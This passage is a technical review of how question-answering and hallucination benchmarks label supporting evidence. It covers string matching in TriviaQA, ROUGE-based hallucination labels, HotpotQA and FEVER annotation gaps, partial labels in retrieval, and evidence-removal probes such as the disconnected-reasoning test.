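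The percentages also describe whole documents or, for Wikipedia, sets of documents, since each question came with 1.8 on average. A document passes if one sentence supports the answer, even if the answer string also appears in ten sentences that don't. The share of individual matches that support the answer could therefore be well below 75%.

Bad labels also change the measured accuracy of systems. BiDAF, a neural reading system that Joshi and colleagues tested, had an exact match of 40.3% on all the Wikipedia test questions and 44.9% on the verified ones. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger system that scored 72.1% and 82.2%, respectively. Some of this ten-point gap may exist because the verified questions are easier, since a person was able to answer each of them. But questions whose documents don't contain the evidence also lower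 a strong system's score more than a weak one's.

Joshi and colleagues also read 100 of BiDAF's wrong answers and found that 19 of the questions had no evidence in any document. That is fewer than we would expect from the audit. BiDAF got about 60% of questions wrong, so if a fifth of all questions lacked evidence and BiDAF failed on every one of them, they would make up about a third of its errors. BiDAF may sometimes have picked out the right string from a text that didn't support it, or the annotator may have missed some evidence.

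### Passages that contain the answer but no evidence

A document-level audit is a poor guide to the short passages that search systems often return. In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) sampled 20 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. They sampled only from questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the gold answer. When they read the passages, they found that in 30% of cases the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for it.

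Citations of this figure should include the sample size, because six cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. The passages were also the search system's top three, so lower-ranked matches are probably worse.

The examples are more informative than the percentage because they show how a passage can contain the gold answer without supporting it. One question asks who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883, a law on hiring in the US civil service, and the gold answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The matching passage mentions the commission only because the act's author later chaired it. Another question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the gold answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage names Mendeleev in passing and then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups, so if anything it supports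 Newlands as the answer.

Some cases are harder to judge. One question asks who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. The passages list Paris Berelc among the cast but don't connect her with the role, so Asai and colleagues count them as giving no evidence. Joshi and colleagues accept a similar list. Their question asks for the female member of Eurythmics, and the text says that the duo consisted of Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart. They count this as evidence that requires some outside knowledge, a category that covers 17% of the question-evidence pairs they sampled. Both decisions are defensible, because recognising Annie as a woman's name is a smaller step than already knowing who plays Skyler. But auditors who allow different amounts of outside knowledge will report different error rates for the same passages.

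Searching the retrieved passages for the system's own answer doesn't help much in catching wrong answers. Asai and colleagues tested this on Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a system that reads many retrieved passages before it answers. They found that 99.5% of FiD's correct answers appeared word for word in a retrieved passage, but so did nearly 95% of its wrong answers.

Mentions of the same string in a document can also differ in whether they support the answer. Cheng and colleagues show a TriviaQA document with three mentions of the gold answer, "Joan Rivers", of which only two support it. They trained document-reading models under three assumptions about such matches. On TriviaQA, the model's F1 was 65.2 when they assumed that every match is right, 72.4 when they assumed that each paragraph with a match contains at least one right match, and 75.3 when they assumed only that the document contains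 one somewhere. On NarrativeQA, where people wrote answers for a particular story, the three assumptions gave nearly equal scores (59.1, 59.9 and 59.2 on a different measure). This indirect evidence suggests that false matches are common in TriviaQA and rare in NarrativeQA, and that an error rate from one dataset shouldn't be applied to another.

### Invented values that appear in the dialogue

None of these audits compares supported and unsupported answers directly, but Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) do so for a related task in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. They tested language models that operate software tools for a user, for example to book a flight. The model has to fill in parameters such as the destination and date, which a simulated user reveals gradually. A value counts as hallucinated if the user has neither stated nor implied it, even if it is plausible.

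Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then searched the dialogue for each value:

| | Grounded values found in the dialogue | Hallucinated values found in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| Tools from another dataset | 81.3% | 56.7% |

More than half of the invented values appeared in the conversation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh explain that models often combine unrelated fragments from it, so a value can be present even though the user didn't specify it for that parameter. If a user mentions a meeting on Friday and then asks for a flight without giving a date, a model that books the flight for Friday has invented the date, but a string match will find "Friday".

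The match detected hallucinated calls with an AUROC of 0.670 on the main test set and 0.731 on the other. AUROC is the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The match is better than chance but a poor basis for a reported rate. Its detection rate is 73.2% and its false-positive rate is 51.1%. Correcting for misclassification means dividing by the difference, 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of four or five points in the corrected share.

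The study's own labels relied partly on string matching, because the automatic labelling program cleared any suspicious value whose exact string occurred in the user's messages. A human annotator then checked the labels for the test sets. If the annotator missed any values that the program had wrongly cleared, some invented values that match are labelled "grounded", and the true figure for invented values is higher than 51.1%. These rates shouldn't be applied directly to question answering, because tool parameters are often short, common values and the context is a conversation rather than an encyclopedia article.

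### Supported answers that fail the match

The table also gives a rate for the opposite error. On the main test set, 26.8% of grounded values did not appear in the dialogue. Many of them were settings, yes-or-no switches or dates that the model had correctly derived. For example, a user who says "tomorrow" supports the value "2024-05-16" without saying it. The same happens with computed answers in question answering. A text that gives 1950 as the year a bridge opened and 1984 as the year it closed supports the answer "34 years" without containing that string.

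A comparable rate cannot be calculated from TriviaQA because its filter removed such cases. The filter reduced the collection from 110,495 question-answer pairs to 95,956. The 13% it removed had no document containing the answer string, and nobody has counted how many of those pairs had a document that gave the answer in other words.

Some of these misses occur because the document uses another name for the answer. The usual remedy is to accept aliases, but this introduces new errors. About 93% of TriviaQA's answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so Joshi and colleagues also accept the other names Wikipedia gives for the same thing. In the document about Joan Rivers, the accepted aliases include "Diary of a Mad Diva", which is related to her but isn't a valid answer. One paragraph matches only because of that alias.

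String matching can't work for some tasks. Asai and colleagues give examples from fact verification, where the system must decide whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim. A passage about John Glenn's first flight-test assignment supports the claim that he was a military test pilot, but searching the passage for the word "supports" wouldn't show that. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. In open-ended dialogue, a reply that purple is between red and blue is supported by a sentence calling it "intermediate between blue and red", but a search for the whole reply would fail.

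A graded measure of overlap seems a natural way round paraphrase. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, computed one for 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about US company filings. Each pair had one faithful and one hallucinated answer, and the score was the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. The medians were well apart, at 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. The quartiles are less encouraging:

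| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers | 0.150 | 0.545 | 0.908 |
| Hallucinated answers | 0.241 | 0.338 | 0.453 |

Faithful answers fell into two groups, one copied almost word for word and the other heavily paraphrased. Hallucinated answers fell between the two. An evaluator who required a score of at least 0.241 would pass three quarters of the hallucinated answers and fewer than three quarters of the faithful ones, which is worse than passing answers at random. A stricter threshold of 0.453 would pass only a quarter of the hallucinated answers but also reject many of the faithful paraphrases.

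The gap narrowed further on a second set of answers, in which a model had been told to introduce particular kinds of error. Mean overlap was 0.271 for confirmed hallucinations and 0.321 for answers that turned out to be faithful. Changing one figure in a sentence leaves most of its three-word sequences intact, so word overlap is least useful for the small factual errors that matter most in a financial filing.

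### Treating a mismatch with the gold answer as a hallucination

Many evaluations use no passage and instead compare the output with the gold answer, recording a mismatch as a hallucination, in the sense of false content. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this affects research on hallucination detectors, programs that try to predict whether a model's answer is false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they often take those labels from ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures designed for summaries.

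The version in question, ROUGE-L, resembles token F1 but takes account of word order. Let $\ell$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the system's answer $a$ and the gold answer $g$. Then:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{|a|+|g|}$$

An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. This rule heavily penalizes long answers. If $a$ contains the whole gold answer, then $\ell = |g|$, and the score reaches 0.3 only when $a$ is at most 5.67 times as long as $g$. With a one-word gold answer, a correct answer of six or more words therefore fails.

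*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of each main type of error; the scores here are calculated from the formula. The most frequent cause of error was length. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that ended in "1813", the gold answer. The reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. For a question about topographic maps, "Elevation" scores 0 against the gold answer "Relief", although both answers are acceptable. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes", so an answer with the wrong number counts as correct.

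To compare ROUGE with human judgement, the researchers took 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small language model, to questions from Natural Questions. Three people labelled each answer. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer agreed with the gold answer in meaning. Refusals counted as hallucinations. The judge had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.957. ROUGE had the same recall but a precision of only 0.401. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but its table and abstract have it low.) These figures fit the following counts:

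| | Answers flagged as hallucinations | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| Language-model judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

People called 70 of the 200 answers hallucinations, and ROUGE flagged more than twice as many. The main text describes the sample as a random selection with a balanced share of cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, while an appendix describes it as a set chosen because they disagreed. They can't have disagreed on all 200, because each flagged 67 of the 70 hallucinations, so at least 64 were flagged by both. From the counts, they disagreed on between 76 and 130 answers. The selection makes ROUGE's failures easy to study, but 100 false alarms in 200 answers is not an estimate of how often ROUGE fails in general.

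On the full Natural Questions dataset, when Mistral was asked only to answer briefly, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its answers as correct and the judge marked 39.0%. Counting the remaining answers as hallucinations gives rates of 92% and 61%. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, ROUGE marked 20.9% as correct and the judge marked 35.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the percentages with the examples were 28.1% and 29.2%. The percentages from ROUGE and the judge were much closer when the models wrote in the same style as the gold answers.

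### How the labels changed the detectors' scores

The researchers then tested existing detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives mean AUROCs over three datasets, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The two entropy methods and Eigenscore draw several answers to the same question and measure how uncertain or inconsistent the model was. Semantic entropy does this by comparing the answers' meanings, and Eigenscore by comparing the model's internal states.

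| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |

Under ROUGE labels, counting words was the best way to detect Mistral's "hallucinations". This is unsurprising because the ROUGE formula makes the label largely a test of length. Eigenscore did well for the same reason, as its scores for Mistral correlated with answer length at 0.894. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On Natural Questions, the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

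The paper's headline result is a drop of "up to 45.9%", which is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on Natural Questions. The 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower score; dividing by the starting score gives 31%. Relative to chance, an AUROC of 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage.

Under the judge's labels, three of the five detectors rose for Llama, some only slightly, and semantic entropy scored best for both models. The judge also makes mistakes, and label errors tend to pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so some of the measured falls may be too large. But the judge's mistakes can't easily explain the change in ranking, since the formula predicts that answer length should do well under ROUGE.

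### A substring check that agreed with people

In a later study, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found that simple matching worked well. They asked models for the capital of a place, the country where something is located, or a place's official language. They marked an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer as a substring, ignoring case, and as a hallucination otherwise. When they checked 750 responses by hand, the rule was right for over 95% of the English responses and over 88% of those in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

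This doesn't contradict *The Illusion of Progress*, because the two studies tested different rules. A substring match ignores extra words, so the twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* passes because it contains "1813". The answer "23 episodes" fails because the string "24 episodes" doesn't appear in it. Of the three errors above, only the confusion of "Elevation" with "Relief" remains.

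The questions were also easier to score. A capital city usually has one name, and the models were prompted to write only the answer. Many answers in Natural Questions can be phrased in several ways, and Mistral often ignored the request to be brief. Unlike the other researchers, Datta and colleagues didn't pick responses on which two methods disagreed.

The lower figure for the other languages is probably due to spelling. Datta and colleagues had translated the gold answers by machine, and most of the translation errors they found were typing errors or variant spellings of names. Even in English, the rule is more prone than ROUGE to accepting wrong answers. A long answer that lists several capitals passes if one of them is right, and "Nigeria" passes when the gold answer is "Niger". The 95% figure applies to short answers about single facts, so an evaluator using the rule on paragraphs would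 have to check it again.

### What a perfect match would measure

Even a rule that always agreed with people about whether an answer means the same as the gold answer would still be affected by the dataset's mistakes. Asai and colleagues read 50 of FiD's errors on Natural Questions and traced 23 to the annotations, for instance because the question was ambiguous or the dataset lacked a valid alias. The rule would count all 23 as hallucinations.

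The rule also wouldn't measure whether an answer is supported. In both *The Illusion of Progress* and the study by Datta and colleagues, the models answered from memory, so their answers had no source text to be grounded in. The labels measure correctness, which is reasonable for a study of false content, but they don't test whether a detector can tell if an answer stays within a source.

The TriviaQA audit suggests how far apart the two measurements could be. A system that returned the gold answer to all 986 Wikipedia questions would have a hallucination rate of zero under the perfect rule, although the annotator could draw only 79.7% of those answers from the documents. A system that gave only those supported answers and declined the other questions would never go beyond its sources, but its hallucination rate would be about 20% if refusals counted as hallucinations, as they do in *The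 Illusion of Progress*.

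## Manual audits of supporting-sentence labels

The worker who wrote each HotpotQA question also marked the sentences that answer it. Because the labels don't depend on string matching, a passage that contains the gold answer by accident should not be labelled as evidence. But the worker can overlook other sentences that support the answer equally well, or mark too few sentences to reach it. Researchers have looked for both faults in HotpotQA and in datasets with similar labels.

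### How HotpotQA's workers wrote questions and marked sentences

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that workers struggled to write a meaningful question about two arbitrary paragraphs, so the researchers chose pairs likely to have something in common. They extracted the links from the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article. For about three quarters of the questions, the worker saw the first paragraphs of two articles, one of which linked to the other. To answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, for example, a reader has to learn from one paragraph that this is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth in the other. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the "bridge entity". They selected the pages about bridge entities by hand, because a country, for instance, has little in common with most of the pages that link to it.

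For the remaining questions, the worker compared two things from one of 42 lists, such as a list of the highest mountains. Some had yes-or-no answers. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, but determining whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

The worker marked supporting sentences only in these two paragraphs, so the label cannot include evidence from elsewhere in Wikipedia. The pay scheme also encouraged speed by giving bonuses to the workers who produced the most questions overall or per hour.

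Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand. They judged that 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs and that 2 were unanswerable. With a sample this small, the true share of questions needing only one paragraph could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The estimate also doesn't cover the whole dataset, because they had already moved 18,089 mostly single-paragraph questions into the training data. Even if a reader needs both paragraphs, a system may find a shortcut, which only experiments that change the evidence can detect.

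Yang and colleagues note, as a sign of quality, that the workers' marks exactly matched the relevant text in the examples the paper prints. It prints only five examples, so the agreement study is much better evidence.

### How far workers agreed

For the agreement study, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from the development and test sets and had at least three more workers answer each one and mark its supporting sentences. They then scored the original worker's response as if it were a system's prediction, using whichever new response gave the highest F1 as the reference. They also calculated an upper bound by scoring every worker against all the others and keeping the best result for each question.

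| | Answer F1 | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worker | 91.4 | 82.6 | 52.3 |
| Upper bound | 98.8 | 96.4 | 84.6 |

The upper bound for joint exact match is 84.6% because on 15.4% of the questions, no two of the four or more workers gave the same answer and the same list of sentences. The gap between the two rows is more troubling because it means that on about a third of the questions, two of the new workers agreed completely with each other, but none of the new workers fully agreed with the original worker, whose list is in the dataset.

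Even the 52.3% overstates agreement, since the original worker had at least three chances to match, but many of the mismatches were small. If 52.3% of the questions have a joint F1 of 100, the rest must average about 63 to give the overall figure of 82.6. Some of the mismatches also come from the wording of the answer. Yang and colleagues report that workers agreed less on sentences than on answers, and suggest that choosing sentences is more subjective.

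This limits what a high sentence score can mean. When the 2018 baseline system received only the two relevant paragraphs, it did about as well as the original worker at finding the marked sentences, though it was still worse at answering. Sentence scores in that setting could therefore do little to distinguish a better system from a person.

Agreement between workers is also an imperfect guide to whether a list is right, because two workers can omit the same necessary sentence or make different lists that are both sufficient.

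### Sufficient evidence and exhaustive evidence

A list of sentences is sufficient if a reader can reach the answer from it. It is exhaustive if it includes every sentence in a specified collection that could form part of the evidence for the answer. HotpotQA's workers had to mark only the sentences they used, so at best their lists are sufficient. But sentence precision counts every unmarked sentence that a system selects as an error, which is fair only if the list is exhaustive.

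An example from fact-checking illustrates the difference. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which systems had to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, and cite the sentences that justify the verdict. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Sentence A, from the article on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County. Sentence B, from the article on the county, says that it is the most populous in the country. Suppose a third article contains sentence C, which gives the same fact as B, but the annotator marked only A and B.

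| Sentences cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enough to settle the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A, C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |

Citing C in addition to B lowers precision, and citing C instead of B lowers both precision and recall. A and C together prove the claim, but a system that cites both scores lower than one that cites only A, which provides no evidence of the county's population.

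The same holds in general. Let $E_1, \dots, E_k$ be all the minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets from which no sentence can be removed, and let $V$ contain every sentence in any of them. Let $K$ be the cited sentences, and suppose the marked set $M$ is one of the minimal sets. Then:

$$\frac{|K \cap M|}{|K|} \le \frac{|K \cap V|}{|K|}, \qquad \frac{|K \cap M|}{|M|} \le \max_j \frac{|K \cap E_j|}{|E_j|}$$

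The left-hand sides are the measured precision and recall. The right-hand sides are the scores the system would get if the annotator had recorded every set and the evaluator used the most favourable one for recall. Missing labels can therefore lower both scores but never raise them. If the task is to find all the evidence, however, missing labels can raise measured recall. For example, if a collection holds ten supporting passages and the dataset marks two, a system that finds just those two has a measured recall of 1 and a true recall of 0.2.

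A low score isn't always caused by bad labels. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, asked Llama 70B, a large language model, to pick out the sentences that support HotpotQA's answers. Its precision was 87.6%, but its recall was only 37.5%. If it had often chosen valid sentences that no worker had marked, its precision would have been low too. In a sample of 150 HotpotQA questions, Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, counted an average of 2.4 marked sentences per question. At that average, Llama found about 0.9 marked sentences per question and cited about one sentence in total. Most HotpotQA questions need at least one sentence from each of two paragraphs, so Llama usually cited too few sentences.

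### Evidence that FEVER's annotators missed

FEVER allows for alternative evidence. A claim can have several minimal sets of evidence, and a system needs to cite only one complete set. Even so, Thorne and colleagues report that the annotated evidence was often incomplete because annotators had to trade thoroughness against speed.

After the competition, three of the organisers and volunteers from the competing teams read some of the evidence that the systems had returned. They sampled from the 18,846 claims on which at least one system had lost credit, and gave priority to claims that many systems had failed and to sentences from the better systems. By the time of the report, they had made 1,003 annotations on 618 claims:

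- They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled as supported or refuted. Of these, 280 were single sentences.
- They found evidence for 87 claims labelled "not enough information". It supported 44 of them and refuted 43.
- They found 3 claims wrongly labelled as supported or refuted.

The contrast between 87 and 3 is expected given the two kinds of label. An annotator who finds one good set of evidence can safely label a claim as supported, but "not enough information" applies to the whole collection, so one overlooked sentence makes it false.

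The 14% figure (87 of 618) is not FEVER's error rate, because the sample was drawn from claims that systems failed. Missing labels are one reason systems lose credit, so they will be more common in this sample than in a random one. Some volunteers also belonged to teams whose systems had returned the evidence, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

The competition's results give some idea of how much the missing sets could matter. The winning system labelled 68.2% of the claims correctly, but its official score, which also requires a complete set of evidence, was 64.2%. The 4.0-point difference comes from claims that it labelled correctly without citing a complete recorded set. The runner-up lost 5.1 points in this way and finished 1.7 points behind. If more of the runner-up's rejected citations were valid, the wrong team may have won, but the published figures are not enough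 to tell.

### How missing labels change rankings

Missing labels would do little harm to comparisons if they lowered every system's score equally. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) tested this by building a dataset meant to include all the evidence for each query, hiding most of the labels, and checking whether search systems still ranked in the same order.

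Rassin and colleagues built D-MERIT, a dataset of 1,196 queries with an average of 50 evidence passages each. The queries ask for members of a group, such as "names of first world war camoufleurs", and a passage counts as evidence if it shows that someone or something belongs to the group. They took the groups from Wikipedia's list pages, collected the article introductions that link to each member, and used GPT-4 to label which of these were evidence.

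They ranked twelve search systems by the share of the evidence that appeared in the first 20 results. Then they kept one labelled passage per query, ranked the systems again, and counted the pairs of systems whose order had changed:

| How the single passage was chosen | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.2% |
| Most linked-to article | 15.1% |
| Shortest passage | 15.1% |
| Longest passage | 22.8% |
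| First evidence returned by one of the search systems | 19.2% |

Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so 15.1% means that ten pairs were reversed.

Random choice works well for a simple reason. Let $V$ now be all the evidence passages for a query, and $T$ the passages a system retrieves. If $m$ is a passage drawn at random from $V$, then:

$$\Pr(m \in T) = \frac{|T \cap V|}{|V|}$$

The right-hand side is the system's recall on the complete labels. One random label per query gives a noisy but unbiased measure of recall, and the noise mostly averages out over 1,196 queries. If the labels are chosen any other way, the score partly measures how well a system finds the kind of passage that the selection method tends to select. For example, BM25 and QLD are both older search methods that match the words of the query. QLD came first among the remaining systems when BM25 selected the labelled passages,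 but last when any of several methods based on learned representations of meaning selected them.

Choosing evidence at random is rarely practical, because an annotator has to find the evidence before anyone can sample from it. For MS MARCO, a collection of about 8 million passages, Rassin and colleagues estimate that an annotator reading random passages would have to judge about 16,000 to find one relevant to a single query.

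They conclude that one label per query is probably enough when one system is far better than another. But labels chosen by a search system still reversed the ranking of 17.1% of pairs whose difference on the complete labels had a p-value below 0.01. To reduce this error to about 10%, annotators would have to label about a fifth of all the evidence. For systems without a significant difference, they would have to label nearly all of it.

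D-MERIT's "complete" labels have errors too. Human raters checked 650 passages that GPT-4 had accepted as evidence and rejected 141, or 22%, even though they could see GPT-4's verdict. D-MERIT's queries have many answers and dozens of evidence passages, so its error rates shouldn't be applied directly to HotpotQA, where each question has one answer and perhaps only a few passages that support it. For most HotpotQA questions, the two labelled paragraphs come from linked articles, which may favour search methods that follow links over methods that find equally good evidence elsewhere.

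### Labels that do not suffice

Labels can also leave out evidence that a reader needs. Behnam and Wang found this in LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's long chat history, with the messages that should contain each answer labeled as evidence. They examined the 51 questions whose evidence comes from more than one conversation and concluded that 8 of the gold answers could not be derived from the labeled messages. In one case, the labeled amounts add up to $850, but the gold answer is $5,850. In another, the gold answer is an average of several people's ages, some of which don't appear in any labeled message.

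An omission is most likely in these 51 questions, so the rate of 8 in 51 doesn't apply to all 500 questions in the benchmark. Behnam and Wang also tested a model on the 8 questions with all the marked evidence supplied, and report an exact match of 55.4% and an F1 of 52.2%. These figures can't both describe the same answers, because every exact match has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. It is also odd that a model could match more than half of the answers if they can't be derived from that evidence. The two worked cases are therefore better evidence of the fault than the scores.

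The marked messages for the $5,850 question add up to only $850, so the annotator either missed a message about another $5,000 or wrote down the wrong total. Either way, a system that answers "$850" is faithful to the marked evidence but counts as wrong. If the annotator missed a message, a system that finds and cites it gets the right answer but loses precision for the citation. A test of whether the context includes every marked message would pass a context containing only those messages, even though nobody could work out the gold answer from it.

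HotpotQA's lists of supporting sentences seem to be better on average. The 2018 baseline had an answer F1 of 58.3% with all ten paragraphs, 63.6% with only the two relevant ones, and 67.0% with only the marked sentences. If the workers had often left out something essential, removing the unmarked sentences should have lowered the score. Some lists could still be insufficient despite the higher average, and 2 of the 100 sampled questions were unanswerable, so no list could be sufficient for them.

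### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to record several sets of evidence and accept any complete set, as FEVER does. In the riots example, this rule rejects A alone but accepts A and C together once someone has recorded that set. Giving no credit for partial evidence is strict, but results on LongMemEval offer some support for it. On 30 of the questions that Behnam and Wang studied, the share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the context contained every required message, then rose to 0.73.

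Like the all-or-nothing test of a retrieved context, the rule ignores precision. The runner-up in the FEVER competition had an evidence precision of 22%, while a system with a precision of 92% came fourth. The rule is also laborious to apply. HotpotQA has at least three extra lists for the 1,000 questions in its agreement study, which is less than 1% of the dataset, and FEVER's annotators still missed hundreds of sets.

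Organisers can instead wait for systems to submit their evidence and then judge whatever is unlabelled. Annotators then don't have to search, but they see only what the participating systems found. Rassin and colleagues tried this on 23 of their queries, pooling the first 20 results from each of their twelve systems. This gave 2,329 passages to judge, of which 346 were relevant. Their own method had found 990 relevant passages for the same queries, and the pool added only 35 more. A new system that searches differently could therefore return plenty of good evidence that nobody has judged.

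*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to find scientific abstracts that support or refute claims about climate change. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the unlabelled abstracts automatically, which is cheaper than judging them manually. Half of the score measures how closely an abstract's facts match those of the most similar labelled abstract, and the other half is a trained model's confidence that the abstract leads to the same verdict. The team that came last in the official retrieval ranking had the highest score on this measure, 0.672, against 0.559 for the official winner. Abu Ahmad and colleagues take this as a sign that the team had found reasonable evidence in abstracts that no annotator had judged.

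The comparison is unfair because the measure keeps only the highest-scoring unlabelled abstract for each claim. The last-placed team returned about four unlabelled abstracts per claim and the winner fewer than two. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two would average 0.67 and the best of four 0.80, with no difference in quality. The measure also gives higher scores to abstracts that resemble the labelled ones, so it may undervalue the different evidence it is supposed to detect. Even this method took noticeable computation, and the organisers had only enough computing resources to run it on one submission per team.

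The cheapest remedy is to stop penalising unlisted citations. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, did this when they tested an assistant that answers questions from a company's internal documents. For about 500 questions, experts listed documents that were sufficient for an answer, without trying to find them all. Kabra and colleagues reasoned that a complete list was impractical, since the documents come from many sources and keep changing. With $K$ as the cited documents and $M$ as the experts' list, an answer counts as grounded if the two overlap at all:

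$$\text{grounded} = 1 \ \text{ if } K \cap M \neq \emptyset, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With the larger of two language models, their system scored 93%, compared with 73% when the same model was only told to cite its sources.

This rule is very lenient towards some answers. An answer that cites one listed document and nine irrelevant ones passes, and the formula doesn't check whether the answer agrees with any of them. A system can raise its score by citing more, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the number of citations per answer. The rule also tolerates missing labels less well than Kabra and colleagues suggest. It ignores unlisted documents only when the answer also cites a listed one. An answer that relies entirely on a valid document the experts didn't list scores 0 and can get credit only if someone reads that document.

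## Experiments that remove or change the evidence

Comparing an answer with a text, however carefully, leaves open whether the system used the text. To test reliance, researchers change the evidence and run the system again. If the system still gives the same answer without the passage that supposedly supports it, it didn't need the passage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a difference between two probabilities. For a retrieved document $d$ and a claim $c$ in the answer:

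$$\text{effect}(d,c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

Its example is a compliance assistant that makes a ruling and cites paragraph 7 of a document. By this standard, the citation is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the ruling.

If removing a passage has no effect, the system may have learned the answer in training, as most models have learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The context may also contain redundant evidence. If two documents both identify Berlin as the capital, removing either one changes nothing, and an experimenter who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the system used neither. Removing all the support at once requires a complete list of supporting passages, which few datasets have.

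An effect above zero can also mislead, because the altered input may be unnatural. Removing a paragraph shortens the context and may leave references to things that are no longer explained. A system might decline to answer for that reason, even if it was answering from memory when the paragraph was present.

### The disconnected-reasoning probe

HotpotQA's questions are meant to require connecting information from two paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how much of a system's score depends on making that connection in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (2020). In one of their examples, the question is which country became independent in the year the cold war began. One paragraph dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another mentions India's independence. If no other paragraph mentions a country's independence, a system can answer "India" without finding out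 when the cold war began. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning.

For a question with two supporting facts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the probe works as follows:

1. Remove $f_1$ from the context, run the system, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Restore $f_1$, remove $f_2$, and do the same.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence.
4. Score that answer against the gold answer with token F1.
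5. Take the lower of this score and the system's score with the full context, then average over all questions.

Step 3 deliberately uses a trivial rule to combine the two runs. Neither run includes both facts, so a right answer can't come from connecting them in the text. Suppose the system answers "India" with confidence 0.9 when the cold war paragraph is missing, and "Korea" with confidence 0.4 when the India paragraph is missing. (The figures and the wrong answer are invented.) The probe keeps "India", and the question counts as answerable by disconnected reasoning. Step 5 gives no credit for a lucky answer in the probe if the system fails with the full context.

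When the task is to list the supporting facts, step 3 takes the union of the two lists. If a question has more than two supporting facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups and keeps the best result. Three facts can be divided in three ways and four in seven, so the probe has more chances to find a shortcut when a question has more facts. The facts can be sentences, but Trivedi and colleagues removed whole paragraphs in their experiments because they found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy.

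XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 after training on HotpotQA. The probe attributed 54.4 of those points to disconnected reasoning, leaving a remainder of 17.5. A much simpler neural network had about the same remainder. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler network, but its remainder was only 3 points higher. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from questions that a system could answer without connecting the paragraphs.

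To check the probe itself, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect information across paragraphs. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the original questions and on the probe. They also tested whether the altered contexts were confusing the models, and found that first training the models on 1% or 5% of the altered questions, instead of none, barely changed the results.

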